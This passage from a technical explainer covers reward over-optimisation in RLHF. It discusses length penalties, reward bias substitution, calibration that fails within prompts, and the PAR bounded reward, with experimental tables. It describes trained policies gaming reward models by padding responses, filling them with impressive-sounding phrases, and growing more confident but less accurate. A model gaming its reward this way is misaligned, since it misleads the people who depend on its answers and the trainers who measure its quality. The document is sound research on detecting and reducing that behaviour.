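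A length penalty that is too strong can itself cause over-optimisation. In the earlier model with a linear length bias, true reward was q + 0.5z − 0.25z² and proxy reward was q + z, where q is quality unrelated to length and z is length in standard deviations. The best length was 250 tokens. The table shows where true reward peaks if developers subtract a linear length penalty from the proxy, using calculated rather than measured figures.

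| Penalty as a share of the length bonus | Multiplier at the peak | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 9 nats | 2.25 |
| 50% | 10 | 62.5 nats | 6.25 |
| 100% | no peak | no peak | no limit |
| 150% | 6 | 22.5 nats | 2.25 |
| 200% | 1 | 1 nat | 0.25 |

Cancelling half the length bonus greatly delays the peak in true reward, and cancelling all of it removes the peak. With a penalty twice as large as the bonus, the proxy rewards short responses as strongly as it previously rewarded long ones, and true reward peaks after only 1 nat, when responses average 150 tokens.

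A linear penalty can also make answers too short when the length bias saturates. In the earlier example, where the bonus stops growing at 100 tokens, the smaller penalty left a length score that peaks at 100 tokens. Strong optimisation would therefore pull responses towards that length, even if a good answer needs 250 tokens.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating a failed correction at partial strength. If a weaker version improves true reward, the full correction overshot. If no strength helps, the correction probably removed something useful for judging quality.

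### Shorter answers that were less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was the score from a recent Skywork reward model minus λ points per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
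| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

AUROC is the chance that the model's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA asks factual questions without answer choices. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. The policies trained without a penalty kept the original model's level of confidence and TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline.

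The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias leads optimisation to exploit another feature that the reward model favours. A length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Rewarding brevity could also favour sycophantic responses. The researchers separately analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and prompt. In the GRPO experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

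The penalty may also have been too strong. Fein and colleagues had found that scores from a reward model in the same Skywork family, apparently this one, barely correlated with length among responses to the same prompt. The model also often penalised verbose solutions, so there may have been little length bias left to remove.

GRPO could worsen the effect of an excessive length penalty, because it divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose the quality scores in a group have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 50 tokens. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens then raises the standard deviation of the total score from 2 to about 4.5, so after division a one-point lead in quality counts for 0.22 instead of 0.5. The weaker incentive for quality wouldn't by itself push accuracy below the original model's level,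 but the stronger incentive for brevity could, for example if shorter responses left less room for reasoning.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can lower a stand-in for true reward even when it shortens responses as intended. It doesn't show that the peak came earlier, because the main comparison is between policies trained for the same number of steps. The policies also had the same β, but that doesn't guarantee the same KL divergence.

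### A correction that works only across prompts

Developers may miss this kind of failure if they check a correction on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues give an example from re-testing the local regression from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the correlation after correction was negative for all four recent models, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. On GSM8K, all five within-prompt correlations were positive after correction, and those of the four recent models were larger than before.

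Pooling can produce this result even if the reward model has no length bias. Suppose every response to a given prompt gets the same score, but prompts whose answers average 100 tokens longer get scores that are one point higher. Let the average length for a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 tokens across prompts, and let individual responses vary around it with a standard deviation of 50, both normally distributed. The pooled curve then rises by

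100² / (100² + 50²) = 0.8 points per 100 tokens.

Subtracting this curve makes the pooled correlation zero. But within each prompt, where length made no difference before, every extra 100 tokens now lowers the score by 0.8 points, so the correction has created a bias towards short answers. If prompts with longer answers got lower scores, for example because the problems were harder, the same method would create a bias towards long answers.

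Best-of-n and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so the bias within prompts affects them. When Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected scores for best-of-n, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was lower than with uncorrected scores in two cases and higher in two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can guarantee that a correction will help after optimisation, even if the test includes the true reward of every response. Their proof uses a proxy that adds together length, a second unwanted feature and true quality. All three are normally distributed under the reference policy, and length itself does no harm. Removing length from the proxy changes average quality after optimisation by

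−(1/β) · Cov₀(length, quality),

where Cov₀ is the covariance under the reference policy. With 1/β at 2 and a covariance of 0.5, quality falls by 1. With a covariance of −0.5, it rises by 1. The same formula, with the second feature in place of quality, gives the side effect on that feature. If the test responses come from a different source, they don't reveal these covariances, so the same correction can pass the same test and then help one policy but harm another.

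Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting. Another twelve reported an improvement in the optimised policy but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a new bias. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised policy's responses.

### A ceiling on the whole reward

PAR, the bounded reward from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, applies the logistic function to the policy's lead over a reference response:

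training reward = σ(r − r_ref).

The researchers average the training reward over ten reference responses by default, although using one worked about as well. The reward rises fastest when the policy's response and the reference response have equal scores, and it flattens as the policy's response scores further above the reference.

This kind of ceiling has a different effect from a saturating length bias. In an invented example, the reference response scores 0, and a padded answer gets a length bonus of 3 points under a linear bias or 0.5 points under a saturating one.

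| Answer | Quality score | Score with linear bias | PAR reward with linear bias | Score with saturating bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and concise | 4 | 4 | 0.982 | 4 |
| Better and concise | 5 | 5 | 0.993 | 5 |
| Padded | 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 3.5 |

The saturating bias ranks the answers correctly. PAR still ranks the padded answer first but greatly reduces its advantage. With β at 0.1, the linear bias multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the better concise one by about 22,000, while PAR multiplies them by only 1.04. But PAR also weakens the incentive to improve a good answer. It multiplies the odds of the better concise answer over the good one by only 1.12, compared with 22,000 without PAR.

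PAR can't change which response best-of-n selects, because the logistic function preserves the order of the scores. True reward therefore still peaks at the same number of samples. A saturating length bias, however, can change which response is selected, so it can move the peak under best-of-n as well as under policy training.

### What PAR did in training

The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. DeepSeek-V3 measured the policy's win rate by comparing its responses with those of the model before PPO. With the ordinary reward, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell. Lowering the ceiling on the reward reduced this problem, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

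The next table gives *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*'s results on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench after one pass through the data. MT-Bench is a benchmark of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. Win rates are length-controlled, and average length is for AlpacaEval.

| Method | Win rate | Average characters | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
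| ODIN's quality score | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Clipped reward | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

ODIN trains its quality score to be uncorrelated with length, but the policy trained with it wrote the longest responses of all and lost every comparison. Removing this correlation during training therefore didn't prevent over-optimisation or even excessive length. This was a single test with a weak KL penalty, so it doesn't show that ODIN generally fails. Chen and colleagues found that ODIN improved the trade-off between quality and length in their own experiments.

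The clipped reward also failed. Clipping limits each score to within one standard deviation of the running average, so the limit can rise as the policy's scores rise.

The researchers extended training to two passes over the data for PAR and the two next-best methods. In the second pass, the other methods' win rates declined while PAR's stayed high. However, the researchers acknowledge that PAR had only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy). It mainly gave developers more time to stop training before quality fell.

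Results with other models and algorithms were mixed. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, PPO with the ordinary reward collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while PPO with PAR remained stable. With Qwen3-4B, neither collapsed. Under GRPO, the ordinary reward's win rate with Llama3.1-8B fell from about 0.68 to 0.52, while PAR's declined less and ended near 0.62. With Qwen3-4B, the ordinary reward finished slightly ahead, at about 0.84 compared with PAR's 0.81.

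With Gemma2-9B, some PPO runs failed in two stages. Proxy reward first rose without a matching improvement in quality, then collapsed along with the win rate. Only the first stage is over-optimisation in the usual sense, because in the second the policy was failing even at the proxy. The researchers suspect that large rewards make PPO's value function hard to train. PAR may have helped less with GRPO because GRPO has no value function.

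PAR also reduces optimisation pressure, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of a stronger KL penalty. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 0.25, so one extra point of raw score adds at most a quarter of a point to the training reward. The KL coefficient stays the same, so the penalty on drift becomes at least four times as strong relative to the raw score. Because the curves plot win rate against the number of training examples, not KL divergence, they can't show whether PAR reaches higher quality at a given distance from the reference policy or just moves away from it more slowly.

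Comparing scores with win rates suggests that PAR still flattens the reward too late. The reward model's predicted chance of beating the reference response roughly matched the actual win rate up to about 0.8, or a lead of 1.4 points. Above that, higher scores were a poor guide to quality, but PAR still raises the training reward from 0.80 to 0.95 as the lead grows from 1.4 points to 3. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* leaves open the question of where the reward should start to flatten.

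Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons from PAR's training on the helpfulness data. One preferred the policy's response 70% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano, the automatic judge for that data. This agreement supports the automatic win rates for PAR, but the check didn't cover the ordinary reward or the other methods.

### Long responses outside the training data

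Responses can keep getting longer even when the length curve has a flat stretch. ODIN's policy wrote responses averaging 3,672 characters, or roughly 900 tokens at four characters per token. After filtering, the training data contained only examples with responses under 512 tokens, so the reward model probably wasn't trained on responses that long. A curve fitted to shorter responses can't show how the model scores longer ones.

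Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much less reliable a reward model becomes on unfamiliar responses. They trained a network to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. A response counts as supported if each of its tokens has a nonzero probability in that data, given the preceding text. They collected responses throughout PPO training, paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt, and used a gold reward model to decide which was better.

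The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the proxy's advantage over chance was about two-thirds smaller on pairs with unsupported responses. Unsupported responses also became more common as training continued.

The length bias could change in the same way. Suppose the reward model's score is flat between 100 and 500 tokens, where the training data contain many responses. Beyond 500 tokens, the score might stay flat, fall or start rising again. If it rises, a policy that reaches this range will again be rewarded for longer responses, even though the original measurements showed saturation.

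Long responses don't prove that the reward model has a linear length bias, though. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* describes ordinary PPO policies that filled answers with impressive-sounding phrases or discussed the right topic without answering the question. When one user asked whether a Caribbean trip would be more expensive than a trip to Las Vegas, the response described Caribbean beaches and resorts at length. If a reward model rewards each attractive phrase, a policy can raise its score by adding more of them, even if the model doesn't reward length itself. A badly damaged policy may also write long responses because it no longer ends them properly. The padding experiment proposed earlier could distinguish these causes if it covered the same lengths.

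Dai and colleagues try to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is reliable. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation, gives any unsupported token the lowest possible value during training and leaves the rewards for supported tokens unchanged. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every move away from the reference policy, even towards responses that the reward model can judge well.

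This method addresses a length bias that appears only on unfamiliar text, but not one that the reward model learned from its training data. If people often chose longer answers in that data, the data supports those answers, and the method leaves their extra reward in place. The best supported policy may still write too much.
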